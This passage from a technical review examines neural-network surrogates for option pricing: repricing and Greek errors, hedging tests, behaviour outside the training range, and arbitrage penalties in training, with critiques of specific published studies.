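| Highway, 7 layers | 71,558 | 0.0039 | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Highway with a modified gate, 30 layers | 390,662 | 0.0027 | 2.40 | 0.18 |

The largest network has the smallest parameter error but the largest mean repricing error. This is partly because the study's average adds the errors of six parameters in their own units. Mean reversion accounts for about half of the total but has little effect on options with at most six months to run. The largest network estimated mean reversion more accurately than the plain network, but its error in the volatility of volatility, which shapes the wings, was nearly twice as large (0.0024 against 0.0013).

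The gap between mean and median shows that a few surfaces had very large errors. If 95% of the largest network's surfaces had errors near the median, the other 5% would have to average about 45 volatility points. Parameter errors of around 2% of the training range seem too small to cause that alone, and numerical error may have contributed. With a week to expiry, the lowest strike on the grid is about 20 standard deviations from the asset price. The option there is worth almost nothing, so its computed volatility may largely reflect rounding. The study attributes the gap to occasional poorly reconstructed surfaces but does not identify them.

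The same networks did much better on rough Heston surfaces with maturities from 0.6 to two years, where the mean repricing error was 0.04 to 0.17 points. On ordinary Heston surfaces, with 200,000 examples, the means were 0.74 to 0.81 points and the medians 0.19 to 0.25. Here too, a lower parameter error did not always mean a lower repricing error. The seven-layer highway network had an average parameter error of 0.0091, against 0.0150 for the plain network, but its mean repricing error was slightly higher.

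The study also used two versions of Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, to examine which parts of the surface the networks use. One version measures how much the predicted parameter changes when an input is replaced by values from other surfaces. The other identifies which sets of inputs are enough to keep the prediction about the same. Both gave most weight to short maturities and the wings. This agrees with theory, in which the steepness of the short-dated smile carries information about H and its curvature carries information about the volatility of volatility.

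These maps are only a rough guide to individual options, because the study transformed the surfaces before training to make the inputs uncorrelated, and each transformed input is a mixture of many volatilities. The second method is weaker still. It calls a set of inputs sufficient unless one of 100 comparison surfaces matches the original on those inputs, to within 0.05 standard deviations, but gives a different prediction. If no surface matches at all, the set passes automatically, as the study acknowledges. With independent, normally distributed inputs, about three of the 100 surfaces would match on any one input, but there would be a more than 90% chance that none matched on two. Most sets would then pass without a real test, which could by itself spread the credit widely across the surface.

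A retraining experiment is better evidence that the surface contains redundant information. After retraining on only the short-maturity third of the 54 inputs on the longer rough Heston grid, the best network had a mean repricing error of 0.026 points, down from 0.041, although according to the study some of the improvement may be chance variation between training runs.

That result is for noiseless surfaces. If a quote is wrong, other quotes that carry the same information help average out the error, so inputs that are redundant in training can be useful in the market. A network that relies on the short-dated wings also depends on the options whose implied volatility moves most with a one-cent price error.

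### Correcting prices instead of parameters

Some methods described as calibration improve the fit without improving the parameters. In *Deep Learning-Enhanced Calibration of the Heston Model*, Zadgar, Fallah and colleagues first fit Heston to market prices in the usual way. One small network then learns a smooth curve of market price against strike, and a second, with two layers of seven nodes, maps the fitted Heston price to a corrected one.

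The test used call options on the Nasdaq-100 and the VIX as of 21 February 2026, with one maturity for each. The errors below are root-mean-square differences from market prices, in index points.

| Options | Heston, training | Corrected, training | Heston, test | Corrected, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100, about 10 days | 149.9 | 9.7 | 126.5 | 48.4 |
| VIX, 53 days | 0.248 | 0.199 | 0.210 | 0.145 |

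The second network changes prices after the Heston fit is finished, so the Heston parameters stay the same, and the correction does not improve the price of a barrier option valued with them. Zadgar and colleagues say that one advantage of using networks in calibration is that the network's error can be separated from the model's, but these tests do not separate them. Each test also uses only one maturity, which makes κ and ν hardest to tell apart.

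The corrected Nasdaq-100 prices are much closer to the market than the uncorrected ones, but still far from it. For a ten-day option struck at the index level, a price error of 48 points is equivalent to about three volatility points. The test error is five times the training error, which suggests that the correction partly fits the particular strikes it was trained on.

The Heston benchmark itself looks faulty. In another of their tests, on S&P 500 Mini options, the Heston fit has a root-mean-square error of 138.60 and a mean absolute error of 138.55. The two can be that close only if every price is wrong by almost the same amount. Changing Heston's parameters hardly affects the price of a call whose strike is far below the forward, so this kind of error points to a wrong input, such as the forward price or the date, rather than a limit of the model. A bank would do better to check the inputs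 to the fit before training a network to remove the error.

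## Errors in sensitivities and hedges

A surrogate can price an option correctly and still give the wrong hedge, because the hedge depends on how the price changes when the market moves. Delta sets the number of shares to hold, and gamma, the second derivative of the option price with respect to the asset price, is the rate at which that number changes as the asset price moves.

### From a ripple in price to a wrong delta

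Suppose that a network's price error, as a function of the asset price S, is a ripple of height e that repeats every L dollars:

E(S) = e·cos(2πS/L).

A ripple of height e and length L in the pricing error causes a delta error of up to 2πe/L and a gamma error of up to (2π/L)²·e. Each derivative multiplies the maximum error by 2π/L, so for a given height, shorter ripples cause larger errors. The table compares the earlier ripple, one cent high and five dollars long but now a function of the asset price, with the one-month calls struck at 100 and 115.

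| | Price | Delta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call struck at 100 | $2.30 | 0.51 | 0.069 |
| Call struck at 115 | $0.016 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Largest error from the ripple | $0.01 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

For the call struck at 100, the ripple changes the price by 0.4%, delta by 2.5% and gamma by 23%. For the call struck at 115, the network's delta can be negative, so a desk that sold the call and hedged with that delta would short the asset when it should buy it. Gamma is as easily distorted as convexity in strike because, in models such as Black-Scholes and Heston, where doubling both the asset price and the strike doubles the option price, the two second derivatives differ only by a factor of (K/S)².

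### Smooth networks and accurate ones

The activation function determines whether a network has a usable gamma. A network of rectified linear units (ReLU) is piecewise linear, so its delta is constant between kinks and jumps at each one. Its gamma is therefore zero except at the kinks, where it is undefined. Linear interpolation between exact prices of the one-month call at every second dollar of the underlying keeps the price error below about 3.5 cents. But delta jumps by about 0.14 at each join near the strike and is wrong by about 0.07 just before and after the jump.

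*A differential neural network learns stochastic differential equations and the Black-Scholes equation* (Chi, 2020) compares seven activation functions on an option to exchange one asset for another, which has an exact price formula. With the assets at 60 and 20, the ReLU network's price was off by 0.015% and its delta by 0.007%, but its gamma was zero, an error of 100%. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had a much smaller price error and a gamma error of 8%, which is harmless because the true gamma there is only about 0.0001. With both assets at 60, where gamma is 0.018, the softplus network's gamma error was 0.15%. The ReLU network's price was off by 87% there, but Chi's training method uses the network's second derivatives, so this does not show how a ReLU network trained on prices would do.

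Even a continuous gamma can change abruptly. Itkin noted that the second derivative of ELU, another common activation function, jumps at zero, and designed a replacement without the jump. But with the parameter Itkin used, the replacement's second derivative still falls from 0.49 to 0.06 as its input rises from 0 to 0.04.

Itkin also cites a theorem by Hornik and co-authors that, if the activation function has n continuous derivatives, some network approximates the target and its first n derivatives as closely as desired. Like the universal approximation theorem for prices, it does not guarantee that training will find this network. The network in *DeepSVM* (2025) is trained to satisfy the Heston pricing equation. The paper describes the network's price errors as essentially indistinguishable from market noise, but its delta and gamma contain noise that the reference values lack. Penalizing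 negative gamma near the current asset price did little to steady the Greeks and made the prices worse.

Another approach is to smooth a network after training. *A deep learning approach for pricing convertible bonds* (2026) prices a bond with a ReLU network, then fits a softplus network to its output so that gamma exists. But the more closely the smooth network follows the ReLU network, the more its gamma consists of spikes at the old kinks. The paper also computes the Greeks in two ways from the same smooth network. Agreement between the two sets shows that the differentiation is correct, but not that the Greeks match those of a trusted pricer.

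Smoothness becomes a handicap near expiry, where the price of a call approaches a payoff with a kink at the strike. The gamma of the call struck at 100 rises from 0.069 with a month left to about 0.38 with a day left. Baradel (2025), in *Constrained deep learning for pricing and hedging european options in incomplete markets*, handles this by blending the network N with a known price f, such as the Black-Scholes price:

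price = (s/T)·f + (1 − s/T)·N,

where s is the time elapsed and T the original maturity. At expiry only f remains, so the payoff is exact whatever the network returns.

Van den Berg's GJR-GARCH surrogate returns a mixture of normal distributions, so the option price is a weighted sum of Black formulas (Black-Scholes written in terms of the forward price). Delta and gamma are weighted sums of the corresponding Black deltas and gammas, so computing them doesn't require differentiating the network. Every term in the gamma is positive, which rules out the negative gammas that a ripple in a network's price function can cause. Sensitivities to the model's parameters still depend on how the network's output changes with its inputs.

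### Training on sensitivities

The most direct remedy is to include the Greeks in the training data. Huge and Savine (2020), in *Differential Machine Learning*, developed this method at Danske Bank for risk calculations that need a new approximation of a trade or a whole portfolio each time they are run. Computing accurate training prices would take too long, so each example uses the payoff on a single simulated path, a very noisy estimate of the price.

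The simulation can also return the derivative of each payoff with respect to the starting asset price. In the Black-Scholes model, a starting price 1% higher makes the final price on the same path 1% higher. The derivative of a call's payoff is therefore S_T/S if the path ends above the strike and zero otherwise, where S_T is the final price. Its average is the option's delta. Huge and Savine train the network to minimise

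(mean squared price error) + λ·(mean squared derivative error),

where λ sets the weight on the derivatives. Since training adjusts the weights by differentiating this error, it differentiates the network's own derivative, which rules out ReLU.

One test of training on payoffs together with their derivatives used an autocallable on four assets, a note that repays early if the assets are above set levels. An ordinary network trained on 32,768 payoffs had a standard error of 1.2 in value and 32.5 in delta. A network trained on 8,192 payoffs with their derivatives had standard errors of 0.4 and 2.5. Generating either training set took about 0.4 seconds. These gains are unlikely to carry over fully to a surrogate trained on accurate prices, because much of the ordinary network's difficulty came from noise in the payoffs.

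The derivative must exist along each path. Digital options, which pay a fixed amount above a certain level, and barrier options have payoffs that jump. Huge and Savine replace the jumps with steep slopes, so the network learns the sensitivities of a slightly different contract. Gamma poses the problem even for an ordinary call, as *Towards Sobolev Pruning* (2023) explains. The derivative of the call's payoff is a step at the strike, and differentiating that step gives zero on almost every path. A network trained on those values would learn a gamma of zero, so this payoff also needs smoothing.

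### What accurate sensitivities guarantee

Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Derivative-Informed Operator Learning for Finance*, extends the method to networks whose input is a whole market curve or surface, and proves bounds that link errors in sensitivities to losses. The simplest bound concerns a stress test. Suppose the network's price is off by ε₀ today and its delta by ε₁. After the asset moves by h, the price error is at most

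ε₀ + ε₁·|h| + ½(M + M̂)·h²,

where M and M̂ are the largest gammas of the true price and of the network over the range of the move.

This upper limit can be loose. At an asset price where the one-cent ripple is zero, ε₀ is zero and ε₁ is 0.013. For a two-dollar move on the call struck at 100, the limit allows an error of about 33 cents, although the ripple never changes the price by more than one cent. A wrong delta can therefore lead to a large stress error but does not always do so.

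The hedging bound is more informative. Someone who sells an option and continuously adjusts a hedge based on the network's delta ends with a root-mean-square error of at most

(initial price error) + √( E ∫ S²σ²·(Δ − Δ̂)² dt ),

where Δ is the true delta and Δ̂ the network's. The integral runs to expiry, and E is the average over possible paths. If the asset price moves back and forth across the ripple, the typical delta error is about 0.009. Over a month at 20% volatility, this contributes about 5 cents per option, five times the height of the ripple.

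That loss is hard to detect when trading is less frequent. A desk that adjusts its hedge once a day for 21 trading days has a typical hedging error of about 45 cents on this option, even with the exact Black-Scholes delta. The ripple raises that error by less than half a cent, while a steady delta error of 0.05 would raise it to about 53 cents. A hedging test can therefore detect a persistent bias in delta but will usually miss a ripple. The bound also assumes that the exact delta would replicate the option perfectly, which is not true in Heston and rough volatility models because volatility has random moves of its own.

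When a desk trades only at intervals, its hedge uses only the network's delta on the trading dates. If those deltas are right, an error in the network's gamma does not affect the result. Noguer i Alonso argues that the network must still be trained on gamma in this case, because the extra term in the bound grows with the network's gamma. An accurate gamma does matter when a desk hedges gamma with options, or uses gamma to explain daily profits, which the regulatory profit-and-loss attribution test covers.

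### What improves and what does not

Noguer i Alonso tested the method on Black-Scholes prices, using a small network with a smooth activation function, tanh. Eight runs with different random seeds each used 1,200 training examples. One version was trained on prices alone and the other on prices, deltas and vegas. Neither was trained on gammas. The table gives root-mean-square errors on 2,000 test cases.

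| Quantity | Prices only | Prices, delta and vega | Average change over eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.358 | 0.301 | −15% |
| Delta | 0.075 | 0.064 | −15% |
| Vega, per volatility point | 0.028 | 0.017 | −41% |
| Gamma | 0.0197 | 0.0179 | −5% |

The change in gamma error varied widely around its average, from a 48% reduction in one run to a 73% increase in another. Gamma at the centre of the training domain is about 0.011, so the typical gamma error exceeds the typical gamma, although a few short-dated options with very large gammas may account for much of that error. The improved delta is still off by 0.064, which is 64,000 shares on options for a million shares.

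The result also depends on λ. In one run, after λ was raised from 0.003 to 0.05, vega was still more accurate than in the price-only network, but delta was slightly less accurate and the gamma error was three times as large. A network can match the required slopes at the training points and still bend more sharply between them.

In a second experiment, Noguer i Alonso fixed the inner weights at random values and fitted only the last layer, using prices from the Heston model and the Bates model, which adds jumps to Heston. Errors in the sensitivities to variance and jump parameters fell by 62% to 76%. Delta errors fell by 23% for Heston and 12% for Bates. Gamma improved by 17% for Heston and 7% for Bates, although the network was not trained on gamma. The fitted function is linear in its weights, so correcting one derivative also smooths the others. Price errors fell by 17% for Heston but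 rose by 3% for Bates.

A third network of this type mapped a curve of volatilities over time to a surface of option prices. Training it on how prices respond to random shifts in the curve cut the error in that response by 44% and the price error by 23%. The extra training did not reduce arbitrage. The share of grid points that failed the butterfly test was 20.1% without it and 20.9% with it, and the share that failed the calendar test stayed at 2.1%.

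The butterfly figures may be too high, because the test formula assumes evenly spaced strikes, while each strike in the grid appears to be a fixed multiple of the one before. With the asset at 100 and a few days to expiry, calls struck at 80, 84 and 88.2 are worth about 20, 16 and 11.8. These prices contain no arbitrage, but the formula gives −0.2, which the test would count as a violation. The same flaw affects the figures for both networks, so it does not explain the lack of improvement.

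### Hedging tests

A hedging test should separate the quality of the hedge from the quality of the price. *KANHedge* (2026) does this by comparing models on their deltas alone, over 10,000 simulated paths. Baradel also uses simulated paths, and trains a network to keep the final profit or loss close to zero. Its results varied less than those of a Black-Scholes delta hedge. But the network could trade both the stock and a call option, so some of the improvement may come from the extra instrument rather than from better sensitivities.

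Bhambu, Baliarsingh and colleagues (2026), in *HARP-Net*, tested hedges on market data for options on the Dow Jones Industrial Average (DJX) and the S&P 100 (XEO). Their HARP-Net model starts from the Black-Scholes price and learns a limited correction to it. In each test the seller receives the observed option price, holds the number of index units given by the model's delta, adjusts that holding at each later observation and settles at expiry. The main test leaves out trading costs. The table gives the root-mean-square profit or loss in index points, calculated from the published mean squares.

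| Options | Black-Scholes | HARP-Net | Best of ten other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJX calls | 3.08 | 2.84 | 6.13 |
| DJX puts | 3.06 | 3.03 | 6.43 |
| XEO calls | 32.3 | 28.8 | 37.5 |
| XEO puts | 34.6 | 32.7 | 38.2 |

The Black-Scholes delta, computed from each option's current implied volatility, beat all ten networks other than HARP-Net on every data set. HARP-Net's error was 1% to 11% lower than that of Black-Scholes, but a statistical test at the 5% level could not rule out that Black-Scholes was as good on squared losses. One recurrent network changed its positions less than HARP-Net in several cases but had larger losses, so a smoother hedge was not necessarily a better one.

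Bhambu and colleagues trained all of these networks to minimise the final hedging loss, so the results do not show how well surrogates trained on prices would hedge. That objective does not determine the price level, since adding a constant to every price leaves delta unchanged.

HARP-Net's small advantage is also uncertain. Bhambu and colleagues divided the data by contract rather than by date, so a test option can cover the same days as a training option on the same index. A network trained on hedging results could then learn which way the index moved on those days. The paper leaves its sample dates blank. A test on later dates would show whether the advantage holds.

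## Inputs outside the training range

A surrogate's test error is usually averaged over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not bound the error at other inputs. Two networks can agree at every training and test point and still give quite different prices a short distance outside the training domain.

Outside the training range, the activation function determines the general shape of a network's output. ReLU, softplus and similar functions approach straight lines for large inputs, so a network that uses them does too, while a tanh network levels off. Huge and Savine regard straight lines as an advantage, because a call's price is nearly flat when the asset price is far below the strike and rises one for one with the asset price when it is far above. In their test on an unreasonably wide range of inputs, a fitted polynomial did much worse than a network.

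Even a network with no error inside its training range can allow static arbitrage outside it if it extrapolates in a straight line with the wrong slope. Suppose a network exactly reproduces the price of a one-year call struck at 100, at 20% volatility and zero interest rates, for asset prices up to 150, and continues in a straight line from there. The call's delta at 150 is 0.983, so at 200 the network gives a price of 99.36. A customer could buy the call at that price, sell the asset short for 200 and be sure of a profit of at least 64 cents.

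### How inputs leave the domain

An optimiser tries many parameter sets before it converges, and Amiriyan and Boutaib point out that some of these may imply volatilities far from any in the market. If the network's prices are wrong for those sets, its derivatives are wrong too and can send the search in the wrong direction. The best-fitting parameters may also lie outside the training domain.

Market shocks and stress tests can also push inputs outside the training range. Banks measure risk by revaluing their books in scenarios more extreme than recent markets, and Antonov, in *How can our knowledge of asymptotics translate into control...*, expects the inputs in such scenarios to fall outside that range routinely. A network can test well without being tested on such inputs. Ding and colleagues train and test their network on different surfaces, but both sets come from market history, so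 the test does not cover a surface unlike any in that history.

A contract can also leave the training range without any change in its terms. Baschetti and colleagues trained their path-dependent volatility surrogate for S&P 500 options on maturities from six days to 13 months. For one-month options, the strikes ran from about 84% to 109% of the index. A one-month call struck at the index level leaves this range if the index falls by more than about 8%, and every option leaves it when fewer than six days remain before expiry.

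### The calibration of 13 July 2016

In the model that Baschetti and colleagues emulate, volatility depends on four weighted averages of the S&P 500's past returns and squared returns. The network's inputs are the starting values of these averages and ten model parameters. The optimiser searches over the parameters, some of which set how quickly the weights on past returns decay. At each step, the program recomputes the starting values from the current parameters and four years of index history, without constraining them to the training ranges.

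By 13 July 2016, the S&P 500 had risen more than 7% in just over two weeks. At the fitted parameters, the average that gives most weight to the latest returns was 1.0856, above its training range of −1.62 to 0.88. Baschetti and colleagues simulated the model at those parameters and found that the network's smiles fell within the simulation's 95% confidence bands. They say they have "no theoretical guarantee" that extrapolation always works.

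This is encouraging, but it is one case. Only one network input was outside its training range, by 8% of the range's width, and a smooth network's output should change little over that distance. The study fitted surfaces from 43 dates but does not report how often an input left the training range. Another fitted parameter, β₂, ended at its lower limit of 0.35, so a better fit may exist below that limit.

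The ranges make such exits likely. To set them, Baschetti and colleagues drew about a million parameter sets, paired each with a random date from the previous 15 years and discarded those that gave unrealistic smiles. They then chose a range for each starting value that left out no more than 2% to 5% of the remaining draws. With four starting values, up to 20% of the draws could have at least one outside its range. The upper limit for the averages of squared returns is 0.11, equivalent to an index volatility of 33%. From 9 to 18 March 2020, the S&P 500 moved by more than 4% every day, equivalent to a volatility above 60%, so all but the slowest averages would have exceeded the limit.

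Filtering out unrealistic smiles also leaves gaps inside the ranges. An optimiser may pass through parameter combinations that the filter removed, where the network has had no training. Baschetti and colleagues therefore add a buffer of examples drawn uniformly from the whole domain without any filter, which makes up about 15% of their 400,000 parameter sets. They advise a share of 15% to 20%, because a larger one would reduce accuracy on typical smiles.

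The buffer gives only thin coverage, since 60,000 sets spread over 14 parameters are equivalent to a grid with little more than two values per parameter. The published test error does not measure how well the buffer works, because the test set contains only surfaces that pass the filter.

### Training on a wider range

The simplest remedy is to train on a wider range than the network will need. *Pricing options and computing implied volatilities using neural networks* (2019) tested this on Black-Scholes prices. The network's largest error was about 0.06% of the strike over the whole training range, but less than 0.04% over a narrower range inside it. The average relative error was almost the same in both ranges, so avoiding the edges mainly reduced the largest errors.

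The extra range uses up training examples. In that test, the narrower range was about a third of the full domain by volume, so roughly two-thirds of the examples lay outside it. This share grows quickly with the number of inputs. If a developer widens each of 14 ranges by 10% at both ends, only 8% of uniformly drawn examples fall in the original domain. Antonov adds that the fit at ordinary inputs is likely to get worse, because training has to balance it against the fit at extreme ones, and that nobody knows in advance which values will be needed.

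*Fast catastrophe bond valuation with neural-network surrogates* (2025) states the domain of its surrogate, which prices bonds whose investors lose money if disaster losses pass a threshold. Average errors in the outermost 5% of each input's range were 6% to 20% higher than over the whole test set. For contracts outside the domain, the paper recommends retraining on a larger one or returning to direct simulation. Retraining is slow, since the original 600,000 training prices took 24 to 33 hours to simulate for each type of loss distribution.

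The paper also tested the surrogate outside its training range, for example at interest rates up to 12% when training stopped at 8%. It checked whether prices ever moved in the wrong direction as an input changed, such as rising with the interest rate, and found no violations in 100,000 small steps for each input. But the check ignored wrong-way moves of up to 10⁻⁶ per step, so the price could drift the wrong way by 0.1 over the whole range, more than 30 times the average error, without counting as a violation. Prices that pass the check can also be far from their correct values.

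### Limits on the optimiser

A bounded optimiser keeps the parameters inside the training range, but not quantities computed from them, such as the starting values in July 2016. Baschetti and colleagues suggest fitting these as four more parameters with their own limits. The optimiser could then no longer leave the training range, and it would probably fit the quotes better. But the starting values would no longer match the actual history of the index, on which the model is based.

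Limiting a calibration search to the training range does not help with stress scenarios or new contracts that fall outside it, and the search can still reach gaps between training examples. Chebyshev interpolation, which approximates prices with polynomials, also needs a domain fixed in advance.

### Networks with known limits built in

For many contracts, a simple formula gives the price at extreme inputs. In *Neural Networks with Asymptotics Control*, Antonov, Konikov and Piterbarg (2020) build a spline, a smooth function made of cubic pieces, that follows such formulas at extreme inputs. They then train a network to learn the difference between the reference price and the spline. The network's output fades to zero outside a chosen region, so only the spline remains there. They tested the method on the SABR model. *Setting boundaries for neural networks*, an article on the trade site Risk.net,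 reported that Numerix, the pricing-software company where Konikov worked, had not yet put the method into production.

Routray and Hientzsch (2024), in *Enforcing asymptotic behavior with DNNs for approximation and regression in finance*, propose a simpler version. For a single input x and a region from L to U, the price is

f(x) = a(x) + N(x)·z(x) between L and U, and f(x) = a(x) elsewhere.

Here a(x) is the limiting formula, which a cubic curve extends across the region, and N is an ordinary network. The factor z(x) is proportional to (x − L)²(U − x)². Since z and its slope are zero at L and U, neither the price nor delta jumps there. On a Black-Scholes call, this network trained faster and was more accurate than one without the limits. All published examples have only one input.

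Outside the region, the price is only as accurate as the formula, and how far out the formula becomes accurate depends on the other inputs. The Black-Scholes example uses a volatility of 10%, one year to expiry and an upper boundary at 1.3 times the strike. For a strike of 100, the call is worth 30.02 at that boundary, so the limiting value of 30 is accurate. At a volatility of 40%, the call is worth 36.94, and the same formula would be 6.94 too low. The boundary therefore has to move with volatility. A model with 14 parameters may also have no known formula in many directions.

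Amiriyan and Boutaib similarly object that many limiting formulas become accurate only at strikes or maturities far beyond those in the market. When they built such formulas into networks that compute implied volatility, those networks performed worse than their other designs. Their preferred design blends three approximations, for low, middle and high option prices, and training determines where each takes over. Extreme prices therefore have their own approximations, but these may still be inaccurate beyond the training data.

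### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A bank can also try to recognise unfamiliar inputs and send them to the reference pricer. The simplest check compares each input with its training range. It would have flagged the July 2016 calibration, but it misses unusual combinations of inputs that are each within range.

Measuring the distance to the nearest training example can catch such combinations, but it works poorly when there are many input parameters. If 400,000 examples were spread evenly over 14 parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, a typical point inside the domain would be about 0.4 from the nearest example, while the July 2016 input was only 0.08 outside the domain.

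How far an input lies outside the training range also depends on how the developer scales it. Van den Berg's GJR-GARCH network, trained on persistence κ up to 0.95, takes log(1.01 − κ) as an input. A persistence of 0.99 is only 0.04 above the training maximum, but on the logarithmic scale it lies outside the range by 39% of the range's width.

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can warn that an input is outside the training range. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) describes the usual method. A developer trains several networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and each returns a mean and a standard deviation. The spread of the combined predictions measures the uncertainty. Networks that fit the same data tend to agree near it and may disagree elsewhere. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian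 Inference* (2026) lists ensembles among the practical ways to estimate a network's uncertainty, since an exact calculation over all plausible weights is not feasible.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that assumes nearby inputs have similar outputs, so its uncertainty estimate grows with distance from the data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) compares a Gaussian process with an ensemble of 40 networks and two other network methods on a fluid-dynamics formula with two inputs. Within the training range, the Gaussian process was about 20 times as accurate as the ensemble. Outside it, their accuracy was similar, and the ensemble had the best score on a measure that penalises both wrong predictions and badly judged uncertainty. The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube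 of the number of training examples, so increasing them from 80,000 to 400,000 multiplies the computation by 125. A pricing model with many inputs is also much harder to approximate than a formula with two.

The members of an ensemble can agree and all be wrong. If every member matched the one-year call's price and delta at 150 and continued in a straight line, they would all give the same wrong price, 99.36, at 200. A Gaussian process can also understate its uncertainty if prices change faster outside the training data than inside it.

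Another approach is to train the network to estimate its own error. The rough-volatility surrogate in *Uncertainty and Explainability in Deep Rough Volatility* (2026) returns a predicted log price μ and an error scale s. For a simulated log price y, training minimises the average of

log s + (y − μ)²/(2s²).

The training loss penalizes a small error scale s when the prediction is wrong and a large s when it is right. The scale covers both the network's error and the label noise. It is useful inside the training range, but outside it the network extrapolates s as well as the price.

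### When the market itself changes

A surrogate of a fixed model stays accurate when the market changes but every input remains in its usual range. The Heston price for a given set of parameters is the same in any year. A rise in volatility changes the fitted parameters, and the surrogate prices the new ones as accurately as before if they are inside its domain. The model may fit the new market badly, but the reference pricer would fit it just as badly.

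A network fitted to market prices can become outdated. Suppose its only inputs are maturity and the ratio of strike to forward, and it is trained while volatility is 15%. For a one-month call with strike and forward both $100, it gives a price of about $1.73. If volatility doubles, the call is worth $3.45, but the network's price stays the same because its inputs have not changed. Checks for unfamiliar inputs cannot detect this error; only comparison with new quotes can. Adding current volatility as an input fixes this example, but the network can still become outdated if the relation between volatility and the slope of the smile changes. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data, but this can drop past crises from the training set.

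A surrogate's training domain can become outdated. Baschetti and colleagues took their starting values from index history between 2009 and 2023, so market conditions outside that history may require a new training set even though the pricing model is unchanged. A surrogate that compresses its inputs, such as Ding and colleagues' network, which reduces each volatility surface to ten numbers, can also fail when a new surface has a feature that the compression loses. The ten numbers may all look normal while the price is wrong. To detect this, a bank would have to rebuild the surface from the ten numbers and compare it with the original.

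## Penalising arbitrage during training

The conditions for no static arbitrage involve only the network's own output, so a developer can check them without the reference prices or quotes needed to measure price error. The training loss can therefore include a penalty for violations at any strike and maturity, including those without data.

### The penalised loss

For a network that returns implied volatility, a typical loss is

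(1/n)·Σ (σ̂ − σ)² + λ_cal·(1/m)·Σ max(0, −∂w/∂T) + λ_but·(1/m)·Σ max(0, −g).

The first term is the average squared difference between the network's volatility σ̂ and the target σ over n training examples. The other two are averages over m penalty points, which need not be training examples. At each penalty point, the program differentiates the network's output to find the slope of total variance w in maturity and the value of g in Durrleman's condition. A point that satisfies both conditions adds nothing to either penalty. If interest rates and dividends are zero, the penalties for a network that returns call prices can use ∂C/∂T and ∂²C/∂K² instead.

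The butterfly penalty works only if the network is smooth, because the penalty on a ReLU network's prices is zero even where a kink makes them concave in strike.

The weights λ_cal and λ_but set how much a violation adds to the loss relative to an error in volatility. If the only violation among 1,000 penalty points is the one in the three-strike example, where g is about −0.17, the average butterfly penalty is 0.00017. An error of 0.1 volatility points on every training example gives an average squared error of 0.000001. With λ_but at 1, that single violation would add 170 times as much to the loss as all the volatility errors together.

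The right weights depend on the units and on the form of the data error, so they range from 0.01 to 100,000 in the studies described below. Developers usually choose them by training the network several times with different values.

The effect of a penalty also depends on the power to which the loss raises each violation. Suppose that fitting the data alone would produce a violation of size v at some point, and that reducing it to x adds (x − v)² to the fitting error. With a penalty of λx, the best x is v − λ/2, or zero once λ is at least 2v. With a penalty of λx², the best x is v/(1 + λ), which is never zero. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) explain in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* that, in general, a linear penalty can remove violations completely at a finite weight, while a squared penalty usually does so only as the weight grows without limit.

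### Where to put the penalty points

The simplest method is to penalise violations of the no-arbitrage conditions at the training examples. Chataigner, Crépey and Dixon (2020), in *Deep Local Volatility*, did this with about 200 market prices a day. They acknowledge that the penalties control the derivatives only at those points, and that the conditions hold elsewhere only because the derivatives change smoothly. Hoshisashi, Phelan and Barucca (2023), in *No-Arbitrage Deep Calibration for Volatility Smile and Skewness*, apply the penalties on a separate mesh because quotes are sparse and unevenly spread.

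Ackerer and colleagues use a grid of 100 maturities by 100 strikes, denser at short maturities and near the forward. The maturities run from one day to a year beyond the longest quote, and the strikes cover twice the quoted range of log-strike. A third penalty, applied at four and six times the quoted range, pushes total variance towards a straight line in log-strike.

Even with 10,000 grid points, a short-dated density could dip below zero and recover between two neighbouring points. If quotes run from 61% to 165% of the forward, points at the edge of that range are about 4% apart in strike, and one standard deviation of a one-month return at 20% volatility is less than 6%.

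A surrogate also needs penalty points spread over its model parameters, because its prices have to be free of arbitrage at every parameter set an optimiser might try.

### An early test on Black-Scholes prices

Itkin trained a network with 33,921 weights on Black-Scholes call prices, and penalised prices that were not convex in strike K, fell with maturity T or rose with strike. The loss multiplied the corresponding partial derivatives by K², T and K, so that all three had the units of a price. It raised each violation to the fourth power and gave all three penalties the same weight λ.

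| λ | Arbitrage measure, training inputs | Arbitrage measure, new inputs | Mean squared error, training inputs (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,008,550 | 248,432 | 6.50 |
| 1 | 421 | 101 | 10.32 |
| 10 | 105 | 25 | 11.95 |
| 50 | 36 | 9 | 12.17 |
| 100 | 25 | 6 | 11.26 |

The arbitrage measure is defined as the total number of failed conditions across all inputs. With three conditions and 182,016 training inputs, that total could be at most 546,048, so the first figure, which is larger, cannot be a plain count. Only the relative change, a fall by a factor of about 40,000, is informative. The fall was as large on new inputs, although Itkin notes that the method gives no guarantee for them.

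Some violations remained even at the highest weight, probably in part because the penalty raises each violation to the fourth power. A violation of 0.01 therefore adds only 10⁻⁸ to the loss before weighting.

The penalty raised the squared error by about 70% at λ = 100, but the error did not rise steadily with λ. Part of the variation may be chance, since an earlier run without penalties had an error of 9.7 basis points after 15 passes through the data. Itkin used 30 passes for the penalised test. Each pass took 40 to 60 seconds at λ = 100, compared with about 15 seconds without penalties.

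The network was also far from accurate enough for trading. A mean squared error of 6.5 basis points in price divided by strike corresponds to a typical error of 2.5% of the strike. For a strike of $100, that is about $2.50, which is more than the value of the one-month call struck at the forward. The test therefore shows that penalties remove violations from a rough fit, but not how much they would reduce the accuracy of a good one.

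### Networks fitted to market quotes

Two 2020 studies of networks fitted to market data made penalties the standard method. Ackerer and colleagues start from a conventional formula for total variance, such as a version of SVI that covers all maturities, and train a network to multiply it by a correction. They fitted a new network to S&P 500 options for each day from January to April 2018 and from September to December 2008, using the same weight for all three penalties. In one test they hid a random half of the quotes, and in the other they trained only on strikes nearer the forward and tested on the rest. The table gives the median daily root-mean-square error on the hidden quotes, in volatility points.

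| Penalty weight | Random half, 2018 | Random half, 2008 | Outer strikes, 2018 | Outer strikes, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
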